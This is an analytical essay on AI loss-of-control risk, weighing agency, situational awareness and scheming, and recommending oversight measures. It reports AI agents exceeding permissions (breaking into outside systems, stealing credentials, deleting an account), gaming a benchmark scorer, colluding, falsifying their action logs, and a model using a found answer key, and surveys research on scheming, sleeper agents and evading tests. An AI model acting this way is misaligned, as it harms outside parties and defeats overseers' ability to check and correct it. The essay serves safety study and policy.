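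This last failure is relevant to stealth because Mythos 5's account of the situation misled the system meant to check it, even though Anthropic found no evidence that the model was knowingly dishonest in its reasoning. A reviewer who relies on an agent's explanation can adopt the agent's mistake, as the reviewer at the hypothetical payment company did.

A working way to quit might have prevented some of the harm. Anthropic replayed the research model's run with an instruction that it could end the task, without penalty, if the environment had failed. In every replay, the model gave up within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. In the actual run it eventually stopped by itself, but that may have been luck. When Anthropic replayed the moment where it had stopped, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time.

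Anthropic has also tested newer models in a simulated version of the exercise, where the only solution was outside the permitted systems. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and its successors Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in roughly 30%. The successors always stated first that the environment was simulated, which was true this time, so it's hard to say how they would behave on the real internet.

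### The sandbox scenario, three months late

The reviewers described much of this, including the open internet connection and the stolen credentials, in a scenario about a badly sealed test environment published on 27 April 2026. Nobody knew at the time that the early version of Opus 4.6 had already broken out of such an environment in January.

The incidents largely support the reviewers' view that an agent in this position doesn't need stealth. The research model did damage while it held a false belief about its surroundings and stopped when it learned the truth, which is nearly the reverse of the reviewers' expectation that knowing its surroundings would help an agent do damage. Opus 4.7's behavior shows that knowing a target is real may not be enough to stop a model if it doesn't also check whether it has permission.

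The reviewers' scenario was more dangerous than the incidents in that its agent started with a powerful account inside its developer's network and ended up beyond the company's control. Anthropic ran its tests on separate infrastructure with no access to sensitive internal systems, and none of the models tried to copy itself elsewhere.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In the July 2026 incident at OpenAI, by contrast, the agents thought a great deal about how they were being assessed and tried to deceive the assessor. The main outside account, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), covers 26 June to 13 July but focuses on the last week.

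OpenAI had set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks. The ExploitGym paper estimates that 30% to 40% of the benchmark's target programs can't be broken into in the required way. Each agent was supposed to work alone, but about 1,200 found a way to leave messages for one another in shared software. Around 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of an unreleased research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released to the public.

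Within hours of starting to communicate, the agents worked out how to produce correct answers without doing the tasks. They did not simply submit these answers, because they had concluded from the benchmark's published description that a scorer would read the record of their work and reject any answer obtained by cheating. They tried to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it, and this effort led to the attack on Hugging Face. METR had an AI system classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, and 97 showed interest in information about the scorer or access to it.

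In fact, OpenAI hadn't set up any such check. The agents could have submitted their forged answers and passed.

So these agents also had a false belief about their situation, but it was nearly the opposite of Mythos 5's. Mythos 5 was more dangerous because it treated the real world as part of a test. Knowing that they were being tested made OpenAI's agents more dangerous. They attacked Hugging Face because of a mistake about the test, although they knew that it was real and outside their task. One of them acknowledged that the attack was out of scope and then reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

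The agents also tried to hide things. At least 20% of those in METR's records showed an interest in altering the record of their own actions, and about 7% falsified small parts of it. In the cases METR saw, they were trying to fool the automated scorer rather than people, but METR also found that agents often reasoned about how to get past security checks. This meets the definition of scheming in a limited way, since the agents covertly pursued goals that OpenAI didn't intend. Those goals were mostly to get a passing score and, in a general way, to help each other.

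It isn't clear that the concealment made much difference. The agents discussed their plans openly in their written reasoning and in more than 70,000 messages and files, which OpenAI could have read. There had also been a warning on 4 July, when heavy traffic from agents caused an outage in the shared software. OpenAI investigated, paused some tests and replaced the software with a fresh copy, which erased the messages agents had left there. It approved new experiments on 7 July, and by the next day agents were communicating again. The attack ended on 13 July, when Hugging Face shut the agents out.

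None of the agents told a human what was happening, and METR's search of about 1,300 records found only three to six that considered it. Some showed restraint. One refused to join what it called malicious activity, and another vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner from a hacked system and ask for access. But more than 90% of the 533 agents that had been exchanging messages for some hours when the attack began took part. This is poor evidence about whether an aligned agent would warn people, because these agents were plainly not aligned, but it shows that being able to recognise a problem isn't enough to make an agent report it.

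The investigation depended heavily on AI. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI with records far too long for them to read, so they delegated most of the reading to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The copies made mistakes that the investigators didn't notice for some time, and often adopted the point of view of the agents whose records they were reading. METR couldn't rule out that the copies had been deliberately misleading, but said the work couldn't have been done in the time available without them. Anthropic's first search of its test records, which also relied on AI, missed the January incident. A later, much wider search covered about 481 million records, of which Claude reviewed 9.2 million.

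People had to ask an AI what other AIs had done, and they could check only a small part of the answer. This is the closest these incidents come to the over-reliance pathway.

### Why the damage stayed limited

Neither Anthropic nor METR reports any deaths or gives a figure for financial losses. The harm Anthropic describes, including stolen credentials, copied user data and a deleted account, appears far below the severe-harm threshold. The extent of the damage at Hugging Face, where the agents reached private databases and code, is less certain because METR didn't assess it. Nothing in METR's account suggests a loss near $1 billion.

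Across these cases, the scale of the harm depended much more on access than on agency. CrowdStrike's update had no agency, but it reached millions of computers because their owners had already given the company's software privileged access. Mythos 5 took almost 1,900 actions and got its package onto 15 systems. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security companies that install new packages in isolation to check whether they are safe. The repository's defences removed the package within about an hour. The outcome might have been much worse if ordinary businesses had installed it first, or if the model had started with the kind of access CrowdStrike had.

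The 2026 incidents also came from an unusual kind of work, in which the developers had asked the models to hack something and had switched off the usual safeguards. Six of the 141,006 runs in Anthropic's first search led to a break-in, about one in 23,500, but we can infer little from that rate about agents that write code or answer customers' emails. None of these organisations reached the point that the reviewers fear most, at which nobody understands the AI's work well enough to correct it. Anthropic and OpenAI were slow to find out what had happened, but they did, and they could still shut the agents down.

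| Incident | Agency | Awareness | Concealment | Misalignment | Main safeguard that failed | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital, 2012 | None | None | None | Not applicable | Checks on new software | Over $460 million lost |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | None | None | None | Not applicable | Checks on updates | 8.5 million computers crashed; severe |
| Replit agent, 2025 | Yes | Unclear | Unclear; it wrongly said the data was lost | Likely; it ignored an instruction | Separation from live data | One database deleted, then restored |
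| Early Claude Opus 4.6, 2026 | Yes | Thought the systems were part of the exercise | None found | Yes, but less worrying | Isolation; the command to quit | One organisation's system entered |
| Claude Opus 4.7, 2026 | Yes | Knew the target was real; assumed it had permission | None found | Yes | Isolation; limits on targets | User data copied; an account deleted |
| Claude Mythos 5, 2026 | Yes | Dismissed signs that the systems were real | None found | Yes | Isolation; monitoring | Malicious package on 15 systems; one database entered |
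| Anthropic research model, 2026 | Yes | Wrong at first, then correct | None found | Yes | Isolation; monitoring | Outside systems entered |
| OpenAI agents, 2026 | Yes | Knew the target was real; wrong about the scorer | Yes, mainly from the scorer | Yes | Isolation between agents; monitoring | Private data and code accessed; full extent not assessed |

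## Does agency matter more than situational awareness or scheming?

Agency matters more than scheming in one sense, because an AI system needs it to cause any harm through its own actions. Scheming probably matters more for the worst outcomes. People can usually correct an honest mistake once they notice it, whereas a scheming system would try to keep them from noticing and might resist correction if they did. Situational awareness is harder to rank, since it can prevent mistakes but also help a scheming system hide.

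### The case that scheming is the greater danger

Ajeya Cotra, in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (2022), imagines a company, Magma, that trains a model called Alex to do scientific research. Human raters score Alex's work on many kinds of tasks, and training strengthens whatever earns high scores. Alex becomes good at planning in unfamiliar situations. It also learns that it is a model in training and how its raters think, because their feedback contains many clues and because Magma wants an assistant that understands its job.

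If a rater believes something false, Alex earns a higher score by agreeing than by telling the truth. Over many such cases, training favours a model that works out what will look good to raters over one that is honest. Cotra calls this behaviour "playing the training game". It does limited harm in the laboratory, but Magma then sets many copies of Alex to work on real research, and they change things faster than people can follow. As human control weakens, the best way for Alex to get high scores, or whatever else it has come to want, may be to take control permanently.

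Magma could hire more careful raters, make Alex explain its choices, or set traps that tempt it to cheat and penalise it when it does. Cotra expects such measures to make Alex behave well from day to day without changing the underlying incentive. Traps, for instance, would train Alex to judge how likely a situation is to be a trap. If Magma penalised Alex for trying to seize control, Alex might only become more patient.

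Cotra thinks a takeover is more likely than not, but only if companies race to build the most powerful models they can, this way of training keeps working as models grow, and companies take only basic precautions against it. She assumes racing and basic precautions to see what would happen without special efforts, not because she believes those assumptions.

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) ties a similar argument more closely to results from machine learning. It describes a system trained with human feedback to grab a ball with a claw. The system learned to hold the claw between the camera and the ball, which looked to the raters like a grasp. A system can stumble on that trick without knowing what a rater is. But a model that understood how people check its work could behave well nearly all the time and cheat only where it expected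 nobody to notice. Penalising the cheating that people catch might then teach it to cheat more subtly, and its supervisors would have trouble telling this from real improvement.

Ngo and colleagues also explain why training might fail to remove a bad goal. Suppose a model wants something its developers did not intend and understands that it is in training. It still has two reasons to earn high scores: people will trust it and give it more to do, and training will change it less, because training mostly preserves behaviour that scores well. The bad goal would then produce the good behaviour. Hubinger and colleagues tested part of this in 2024 by training models to behave well in training and badly once the date suggested that they were in use. In the largest models, the bad behaviour often survived safety training. Because the researchers trained the behaviour in, the experiment is evidence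 about how hard it is to remove, not how often it arises.

Agency alone isn't enough for catastrophic harm. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) looks at systems that make plans, outperform the best people at tasks that bring real power (such as hacking or military strategy), and have "strategic awareness", meaning that they understand what they could gain by having power over people and the world. AlphaGo makes plans, but it models only the Go board, so it could never conclude that it would win more games if nobody could switch it off. A system with strategic awareness could reach a similar conclusion about almost any goal.

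Carlsmith singles out power-seeking systems mainly because they would resist human efforts to stop them. Radioactive contamination is difficult to clean up, but it doesn't try to spread. Similarly, a system that doesn't seek power may do a lot of damage, but only with the power it already has, and it won't try to keep that power when people intervene. He therefore finds it hard to see why people would fail to contain the problem before it threatened humanity as a whole. When he published the report, he put the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5%. A year later he had raised this to more than 10%.

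The honest agent at the hypothetical payment company deleted a backup job by mistake. A single attempt to restore the backups would have exposed the problem, and the agent would then have helped to fix it. A scheming agent that wanted the backups gone could have prepared for that test, perhaps by keeping one good copy and deleting it afterwards. An engineer who found one honest mistake could also search the rest of the software for similar ones. A schemer that learned of the discovery could switch to a different method.

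Better models should make fewer honest mistakes. But Ngo and colleagues point out that if a model plans towards the wrong goal, improving its predictions may just make it better at reaching that goal. A clean record is also less reassuring when a model may have the wrong goal. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio and colleagues argue that a misaligned system weaker than its overseers would do best to hide its goals, and even to cooperate, until it was strong enough not to need to.

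### Do people correct ordinary mistakes?

The weakest part of this case is the assumption that people will notice an ordinary mistake in time. The payment company went eight months without noticing that its backups had stopped. An honest agent's mistake can therefore be as hard to notice as a schemer's sabotage, at least until it does damage.

The aftermath is different because nothing works against the people trying to recover. The payment company's disaster is enormous, but it ends. Other companies keep running while engineers rebuild the system and regulators investigate. For a mistake to become permanent and worldwide, people would have to keep failing to respond long after its effects were obvious. Gradual disempowerment might be an exception, but it requires much more than one bad change to a program.

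Much of the disagreement is therefore about scale. Barrett and colleagues, who made the claim about agency, count a loss of $1 billion as severe. One premise of Carlsmith's argument concerns power-seeking that causes more than $1 trillion of damage, and the next concerns the permanent disempowerment of nearly everyone. Agency and poor oversight could quite plausibly be enough to cause a billion-dollar loss but not permanent disempowerment.

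Cotra also expected ordinary safety work to eliminate most everyday failures in a model like Alex, such as erratically deleting an entire codebase. Safety work hasn't eliminated these failures yet. Replit's agent deleted a live database in 2025, and Claude models broke into real organisations' systems in 2026 while trying to finish their tasks. Alex is far more capable than these models, so Cotra may still be right. But ordinary failures remain unsolved for now, so people can't set them aside while they prepare for scheming.

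### Capability, propensity and environment

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats agency as one ingredient among many. In its chapter on active loss of control, Bengio and colleagues name three factors that would all have to be present:

- **Capability:** the system is able to undermine human control.
- **Propensity:** it tends to use that ability in harmful ways, either because someone directs it to or because it is misaligned.
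- **Environment:** people deploy it where it has, or can get, the access and opportunity to do harm.

The Report lists agency as a capability, alongside deception, situational awareness, persuasion, evading oversight, predicting what people believe, and a system's ability to make and maintain copies of itself. Experts disagree about which combination would be enough. Bengio and colleagues expect that a system would need to use several of these abilities together, over a long period and in the real world. In February they judged that no agent could yet work by itself for long enough, but METR's latest time horizons make that judgement look less secure.

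They divide the environment into how critical the surrounding systems are, what the AI can reach, and what it has permission to do. An AI that manages cloud computers has opportunities to copy itself that a customer-service chatbot doesn't, even if both use the same model.

In the over-reliance pathway, two of the three factors are present: the AI has agency, and the organisation has given it access to something important. But a fully aligned model lacks the third factor, a harmful propensity, so its mistakes fall outside this account of loss of control. People's failure to check the model's work takes the place of that propensity.

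The three factors also can't show whether agency matters more than scheming. If a disaster requires capability, propensity and environment together, all three are equally necessary, because removing any one prevents it.

### How good is the evidence for each property?

In October 2026, Uuk and colleagues published the most systematic attempt so far to judge the evidence on loss of control. They drew eight properties from published accounts of how it might happen, including those by Cotra, Carlsmith, and Ngo and colleagues, and assessed 19 studies of whether AI systems have these properties. Three of the researchers independently scored each study on whether it measured the intended property, whether it covered all of that property, and whether its results were likely to hold outside the experiment.

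Uuk and colleagues call autonomy, by which they mean much the same as agency, a "necessary condition" for loss of control. This supports the reviewers less than it appears to, because Uuk and colleagues assess only active, not passive, loss of control. They also describe all eight properties as necessary contributors, according to the accounts they reviewed. Agency stands out mainly because they found it at the centre of every account.

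The ratings below describe the strength and direction of the evidence, not probabilities. "Weakly plausible" means the evidence supports the property but has serious limitations. The last column gives the rating under stricter and more lenient scoring. Some studies bear on several properties, so the numbers add up to more than 19.

| Property | Studies | Rating | Stricter to more lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
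| Agency | 3 | Weakly plausible | Speculative to highly plausible |
| Autonomous replication | 2 | Speculative | Speculative to weakly plausible |
| Goal misgeneralisation | 1 | Weakly plausible | Speculative to weakly plausible |
| Persuasion | 2 | Weakly plausible | Speculative to weakly plausible |
| Reward hacking | 2 | Weakly plausible | Speculative to weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation | 2 | Weakly plausible | Speculative to weakly plausible |
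| Situational awareness | 6 | Weakly implausible | Highly implausible to weakly plausible |
| Strategic deception | 7 | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible to highly plausible |

Agency is rated no better than deception, and its rating is less stable. Uuk and colleagues were asking whether agency in a few domains, mostly programming, would carry over to dangerous ones, which helps explain why the rating isn't better even though companies already sell millions of agents. Their evidence stops at mid-2025, so the rating is also a poor guide to the agents of late 2026.

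In most of the deception studies, researchers steered the model firmly towards deceiving someone, for example by giving it a goal it could reach only by deception. These experiments are fairly good evidence that models can deceive people strategically, but they provide little evidence of how often models would do so unprompted.

Situational awareness is the only property with evidence mostly against it. The most heavily weighted study was the DeepMind paper on which the company based its safety case. Uuk and colleagues scored its coverage of situational awareness as reasonable, but Barrett and colleagues thought much less of it because the awareness tests were so similar. Lowering the paper's score might not change the overall rating, because two other studies also found evidence against situational awareness, but the rating would lose its strongest support.

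### What researchers have learned about awareness since

Newer models recognise many tests, regardless of how well they understand their own workings. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) collects several examples. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had noticed something odd about the questions in BrowseComp, a test of web research. The model guessed which test it was taking, found the answer key and used it.

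Models may also recognise a test without mentioning it. Anthropic's researchers examined models' internal activity and found signs of recognition in about 26% of problems from a programming benchmark and 16% of cases in a test of destructive coding. The figure was below 1% in real conversations that users had agreed to share. In one alignment test, roughly 9% of Claude Opus 4.7's transcripts included a stated suspicion that it was being tested. The 26% and 9% figures come from different tests, so the difference between them doesn't measure how often recognition goes unmentioned.

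Models often behave better when they recognise a test, which makes them harder to evaluate. OpenAI and Apollo Research trained models not to scheme, and the models took fewer covert actions afterwards but also became more aware of being tested. When the researchers suppressed the models' reasoning about the test, covert actions increased. Some of the apparent gain in safety may therefore have come from the models recognising that they were being tested.

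The effect isn't uniform, though. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* reports that Google's Gemini models misbehaved in about 2–3% of simulated scenarios, and in up to 8% when the software running the scenarios put more pressure on them to misbehave. Gemini usually acted more safely when it recognised a test, but sometimes recognising one led it to misbehave. Reasoning related to scheming was also noticeably more common in Gemini 3 models than in Gemini 2.5. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), Knecht and colleagues edited the reasoning of open-weight models to add or remove remarks about being in a test, and this had at most small effects on the answers.

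Vishwarupe and colleagues offer a simple way to express the problem. Let P_T be how often a model does something in tests and P_D how often it does the same thing in real use. The "evaluation differential" is the difference:

ED = P_T − P_D

In their invented example, a model schemes in 5% of tests, and its developer wants to claim that it schemes no more than 10% of the time in use. If other evidence suggests that ED is about −20 percentage points, the rate in use is about 25%, so the claim is false despite the low test result. Running more tests of the same kind wouldn't help. The researchers prove that even an average over testing and use can't reveal the difference, because a model that always misbehaves in one setting and never in the other has the same average as a model that misbehaves half the time in both.

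Situational awareness therefore matters even when it causes no direct harm. It makes people less sure how often a model schemes, which they need to know to decide whether scheming or ordinary error is the bigger problem.

### An example with two routes

A necessary condition need not be the most important one, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a company's AI agent could cause a disaster in two independent ways during its years of service.

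In the ordinary-error route, there is a 0.2 chance that oversight fails. If it does, there is a 0.05 chance that the agent makes a severe error that nobody catches. In the scheming route, there is a 0.02 chance that the agent schemes. If it does, there is a 0.5 chance that oversight fails to stop it. Each route has a probability of 0.01:

ordinary error: 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01

scheming: 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01

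The chance of at least one disaster is 1 − (0.99 × 0.99), or about 0.02. The table gives the total after various changes, and the results if the chance of scheming is ten times higher.

| Change | Total risk if the chance of scheming is 0.02 | Total risk if it is 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.020 | 0.109 |
| Remove agency | 0 | 0 |
| Remove scheming | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Cut ordinary oversight failure tenfold | 0.011 | 0.101 |

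Removing agency always reduces the risk the most, but that doesn't show that agency is the main danger, since cutting off the electricity would also reduce the risk to zero. Removing agency would also leave a company without the AI agent it bought. And the risk falls to zero only if we leave out misuse and unchecked advice, through which AI can do severe harm without agency.

The other rows are more useful because they describe changes a company might want to make. If the chance of scheming is 0.02, removing scheming and improving ordinary oversight reduce the risk by almost the same amount. If it is 0.2, removing scheming eliminates about nine tenths of the risk, and better ordinary oversight hardly helps. Agency is necessary in both cases, so the company can't use that fact to decide what to work on.

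Situational awareness could affect both routes. An agent that understood its surroundings better might make fewer severe errors, which would lower the 0.05. If the agent were scheming, the same understanding might help it evade its overseers, which would raise the 0.5. Whether more awareness is good or bad on balance depends on how likely scheming is.

The example unrealistically treats the routes as independent. A company that has stopped reading its agent's changes is exposed to both mistakes and sabotage, so better oversight should help with both. Suppose the improvement that cuts ordinary oversight failure tenfold also lowers a schemer's chance of success from 0.5 to 0.2. With a 0.02 chance of scheming, the total risk falls to about 0.005, half of what would remain if the company eliminated scheming instead. This estimate may be too hopeful, since a schemer would look for whatever the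 new checks missed.

### How much worse would scheming be?

The numbers so far treat both disasters as equally bad. Bengio and colleagues, in their paper on superintelligent agents, stress that an unlikely event can be as worrying as a likely one if it is severe enough. If a disaster caused by scheming would be k times as bad as one caused by an ordinary error, and s is the chance of scheming, the expected harm is:

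expected harm = 0.01 + k × s × 0.5

Scheming then accounts for more than half of the expected harm whenever s, the chance of scheming, is greater than 0.02/k. That threshold is 2% if k is 1, and one in 50,000 if k is 1,000, the ratio of Carlsmith's trillion dollars to the reviewers' billion. Few people who study the subject would be confident that the chance is below one in 50,000.

This is probably the best argument for putting scheming first, but it depends heavily on k. Most scheming might be petty. OpenAI's agents deceived a scorer in July 2026 mainly to pass a benchmark, and the known harm was far below a trillion dollars. An agent that covertly cheats on its own work and one that tries to take over a country are both scheming, but they shouldn't have the same k. A large enough k makes almost any danger outweigh all the others, so anyone who chooses a large k needs to explain how the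 disaster would happen. Carlsmith does explain this, arguing that the system would keep gaining power while people tried to stop it.

### Which is easier to change?

People might sensibly work on a smaller danger first if they know how to reduce it. Customers pay for agency, but both they and developers would be glad to get rid of scheming, and the obstacle to doing so is technical.

Some of the people most worried about hidden goals have concluded that agency is the better thing to change, even though they consider scheming the greater danger. Bengio and colleagues proposed the non-agentic Scientist AI because they doubted that anyone could reliably give a powerful agent safe goals.

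In a later essay, Carlsmith argues that there is a lot of room between perfect motives and perfect barriers. He sets out what would have to be true before an AI sought power against its developers' wishes. It would need to plan, to stick to its plans, and to consider seeking power as an option. It would need to care about results far enough in the future for the power to be useful. And seeking power would have to look better to it than carrying on as normal. He expects developers to build systems that meet most of the conditions about planning and long-term aims, since good AI employees would need the same qualities. He is much less sure about the last condition, which amounts roughly to this:

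p × S + (1 − p) × F > N

Here p is the AI's estimate of its chance of success; S is the value it places on succeeding, less anything it would dislike doing along the way; F is the value it places on trying and failing; and N is the value it places on carrying on as normal. If N is 50, S is 100 and F is 0, the AI will seek power only if it thinks its chance of success is above 50%. If its dislike of lying and stealing lowers S to 60, the threshold rises to about 83%.

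People can therefore make an AI with imperfect motives behave well by changing its options, for instance by lowering p, by improving its motives somewhat, or both. Societies deal with theft similarly, by fitting locks and teaching children that stealing is wrong. This approach works less well as an AI becomes more powerful. If p is close to 1, barriers and the risk of failure hardly matter, and nearly everything depends on whether the AI prefers S to N.

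The reviewers treat agency and situational awareness as separate capabilities. Carlsmith counts the ability to consider seeking power as part of the relevant kind of agency, and that ability requires a good understanding of the world and of one's place in it. For Carlsmith, the two would be hard to rank, because this kind of agency depends on situational awareness.

Changing an AI's options also limits honest mistakes. If the payment company's agent had lacked permission to delete backup jobs, it would not have mattered whether it wanted to delete one or misunderstood what the job was for.

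## What should developers and regulators check and limit?

Developers should limit what an AI agent can access and do, and keep measuring whether people can catch and reverse its mistakes. Regulators should ask to see those measurements. Testing a model for scheming is still worthwhile, but an agent that passes every such test could do severe harm at an organisation that has stopped checking its work.

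### What a safety case has to cover

Engineers in aviation, nuclear power and medical devices never treat product tests as sufficient evidence of safety. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* argues that AI developers shouldn't treat model tests that way either. Developers keep updating a model between major releases, so results for one version may not hold for the next. The model may also have had access to the software that tests it. Tests of a model also can't show whether managers will keep up their checks under commercial pressure, or whether employees can report a problem without being blamed.

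According to the reviewers, a system that could cause severe harm typically needs a failure probability of around one in a billion. To be 95% confident of a rate that low from tests alone, a developer would need about three billion trials in a row without a failure, under conditions that resemble real use. Nobody can run that many realistic trials on an AI agent, so developers have to rely partly on limiting the damage a failure can do.

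The reviewers want developers to describe the deployment as well as the model: which teams use it and for what, which tools and networks it can reach, who can block an action and who can shut the system down. A developer should also list in advance the changes that would invalidate the safety case, such as a new model version or wider use. Over-reliance suggests adding to that list a decline in the share of faults that staff catch, because otherwise a safety case could stay in force long after the oversight it assumes has gone.

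### The Loss of Control Playbook

In November 2025, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research published *The Loss of Control Playbook*, which starts from the fact that researchers don't agree on which capabilities lead to loss of control, or at what level. They therefore recommend limiting three things outside the model:

- **Deployment context** is the job together with its surroundings. An AI that transcribes old documents for an army is much less dangerous than one that helps the same army choose targets.
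- **Affordances** are the things a system can technically reach, such as email, the internet or a cloud account.
- **Permissions** are what it may do with them. An agent might be able to open a social media site but have permission only to read it.

Developers and regulators should ask whether an AI system's job requires each affordance and permission it has. They should rule out some deployments, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the benefits.

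In the hypothetical payment company case, letting the agent propose deletions but not carry them out would not have prevented the disaster, because a reviewer took less than a minute to approve the fatal deletion. A storage system that blocked anyone from deleting the last working backup would have prevented it. Limits that software enforces are also safer than limits in an agent's instructions, because they still apply if the agent forgets its instructions. In Tencent's ten-domain experiment, restoring forgotten instructions stopped the violations.

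Stix and colleagues also distinguish three degrees of loss of control. "Deviation" covers harm that is limited and fairly easy to contain, such as the Replit agent's deletion of a database. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage that people can eventually contain, but with difficulty. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and affects all of humanity, as extinction would. Stix and colleagues place the line between deviation and bounded loss of control at about $1.4 billion in losses, adapting a threshold the US government uses for national emergencies.

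Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works to see which degree of loss of control researchers usually have in mind. They found 40 scenarios, of which only 12 were concrete enough to estimate their cost. Eight of these were bounded and four were strict. The least expensive would cost about $30 billion, so the literature is of little help to a company that wants to prepare for a loss of one or two billion. The classification also doesn't handle severe but brief harm well, because it describes severity and persistence as separate dimensions but uses the same cost estimate for both. The CrowdStrike update, for example, caused severe harm even though the company withdrew it within an hour and a half.

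### Malfunctions without misalignment

The *Playbook* supports the reviewers' claim about aligned models most directly where it discusses malfunctions. Stix and colleagues argue that "pure malfunctions" would remain even if researchers solved alignment. Their example is a rare string of characters, "SolidGoldMagikarp", that some early GPT models treated as the word "distribute". The models did this because they had never learned to use the string, not because they had a bad aim. The category also includes failures of reliability, so the payment agent's mistake about the backup job would probably count.

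They also argue that society is likely to reach a "state of vulnerability", in which a capable system has enough access to cause a disaster as soon as something goes wrong. Since nobody can prove in advance that nothing will ever go wrong, they expect most such futures to end in loss of control.

The weak point is the word "eventually". If the chance of disaster is q each year, the chance of at least one in n years is:

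1 − (1 − q)^n

With q at 1%, this comes to about 63% over a century. With q at 0.01%, it is about 1%. Both probabilities approach certainty over a long enough period, but most people would accept only the lower one over a century. Stix and colleagues deliberately give no probabilities, so their argument shows that perfect safety is impossible but not how close to it people could get.

### A control loop, worked through

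Engineers can use System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a technique from other hazardous industries, to find where a particular deployment could fail. It is based on the System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes (STAMP), which treats accidents as failures of control rather than just failures of individual parts. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) apply both to AI in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, and stress that a system can become dangerous even when every AI in it works exactly as trained. Carlucci and colleagues (2026) used STPA on a coding agent. These two papers and the review of DeepMind's safety case share an author, Sean Fillingham, so their agreement isn't independent.

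In the payment company's control loop, the agent writes a change, a reviewer approves it, and the deployment pipeline (the software that puts changes live) installs it. Staff see the monitoring results and can stop the agent or roll the change back.

STPA begins with the loss to prevent, which in this case is that nobody can work out who has paid whom. The analyst then describes the hazard, a state of the system that could lead to that loss. Here, the hazard is that the live software contains a change that staff can't reverse in time. The analyst then restates the hazard as a safety constraint that no change may go live unless staff can reverse its effects before they do serious harm.

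Next, the analyst takes each control action and asks how it could be unsafe. It might be missing, be the wrong thing to do, come too early or too late, or last for the wrong length of time. Finally, the analyst looks for causes. For the payment company, part of the result might look like this:

| Control action | How it could be unsafe | Possible cause | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer approves a change | It removes the only backup | The reviewer trusts the agent's explanation | The reviewer finds out what the job does before reading the explanation |
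| Pipeline installs the change | It goes live before the monitor reports | Monitoring starts after the agent finishes | The pipeline holds deletions until the report arrives |
| Staff stop the agent | They act too late | The engineer on duty needs a manager's permission | Anyone on duty may stop it |
| Staff roll the change back | The code returns but the missing data doesn't | Nobody has practised restoring data | Staff restore a backup every month |

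The rollback row is the most instructive because the company still isn't safe even though everyone does the right thing. Carlucci and colleagues list similar problems with stopping an agent. The agent may have started other programs that keep running, or it may still hold a working credential after staff have changed its permissions. Stopping it halfway through moving a database could leave the data fragmented.

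They also stress delay. For the loop to work, the times have to satisfy this condition:

time to notice + time to decide + time to act < time until serious harm

In the generic company modelled on published descriptions, a person looks at a suspicious session about half an hour after it ends. Knight Capital was losing about $10 million a minute, so a half-hour delay would have cost it about $300 million before anyone began to decide what to do. At the payment company, nobody noticed the problem for eight months. A faster off-switch would not have helped, but trying to restore a backup every month would have revealed the problem within weeks.

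STPA lists ways a system can fail but doesn't estimate how likely they are. Carlucci and colleagues used a language model to generate about 250 scenarios, which they reduced to about 30 general types, and they acknowledge that other analysts would have produced a different list. The 2025 paper covers only a simple loop and leaves out systems with several AI agents or no single controller, which companies increasingly use.

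### Measures of oversight

A company can measure whether its safeguards still work. Carlucci and colleagues suggest that auditors compare how much agents produce with how much reviewers can handle, sample the reviewers' work, measure the delay between an alert and a response, and check the number and age of exceptions to the permission rules. Auditors could learn a good deal about over-reliance from these checks.

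The number of changes per reviewer is the easiest measure to collect. If it doubles in a year and the reviewers work the same hours, each change gets half as much review time on average. An agent can easily distort the count by bundling fifty edits into one change, so the company should also record the size of each change and the time spent reviewing it.

The detection rate for planted faults is more informative, since it measures what reviewers catch rather than how busy they are. Testers slip known faults into the queue and make sure that none goes live. Small samples can mislead. If reviewers catch 18 faults out of 20, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 99%. To be 95% confident that reviewers miss fewer than one in 20, a company would have to plant 59 faults and see them catch every one. The planted faults also need to resemble the dangerous ones, because reviewers who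 spot every spelling mistake in a program may still approve the removal of its only backup.

A company has to hold unannounced drills to measure how long it takes to stop an agent, and pay attention to the slowest one. If nine drills take two minutes and the tenth takes three hours because the right person is asleep, the three-hour result matters most for an emergency. A drill should end only when every program the agent started has stopped and the agent's credentials no longer work.

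The last thing to check is the share of an agent's actions that staff can reverse. Even if it is 99.9%, an agent that makes 40 million changes a year will make 40,000 that nobody can undo. An estimate of this share is useless unless staff test it in practice runs. The payment company, for example, would have wrongly counted the deletion of its backup job as reversible because the code was easy to restore.

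These figures help only if someone acts when they get worse. A company could decide in advance that if reviewers catch fewer than 80% of planted faults in a month, the agent loses permission to change live software until they improve. Managers could still overrule this, but they would have to do so openly, whereas drift usually happens without anyone deciding on it.

### What the limits cost

Stix and colleagues admit that every limit makes an agent less useful, and they expect companies and governments to loosen the limits over time to gain efficiency or stay ahead of rivals. They also think that more capable systems may persuade people to give them more access.

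Some people doubt that particular limits are worth their drawbacks. Anthropic, for example, replaced most requests for human approval with a more effective automated check. Shah and colleagues at DeepMind doubt that a mistake alone would cause severe harm. If they are right, extra precautions against mistakes would prevent very little in most industries. The Alignment Forum essay on gradual disempowerment argues that refusing to hand decisions to an aligned AI could be a grave mistake.

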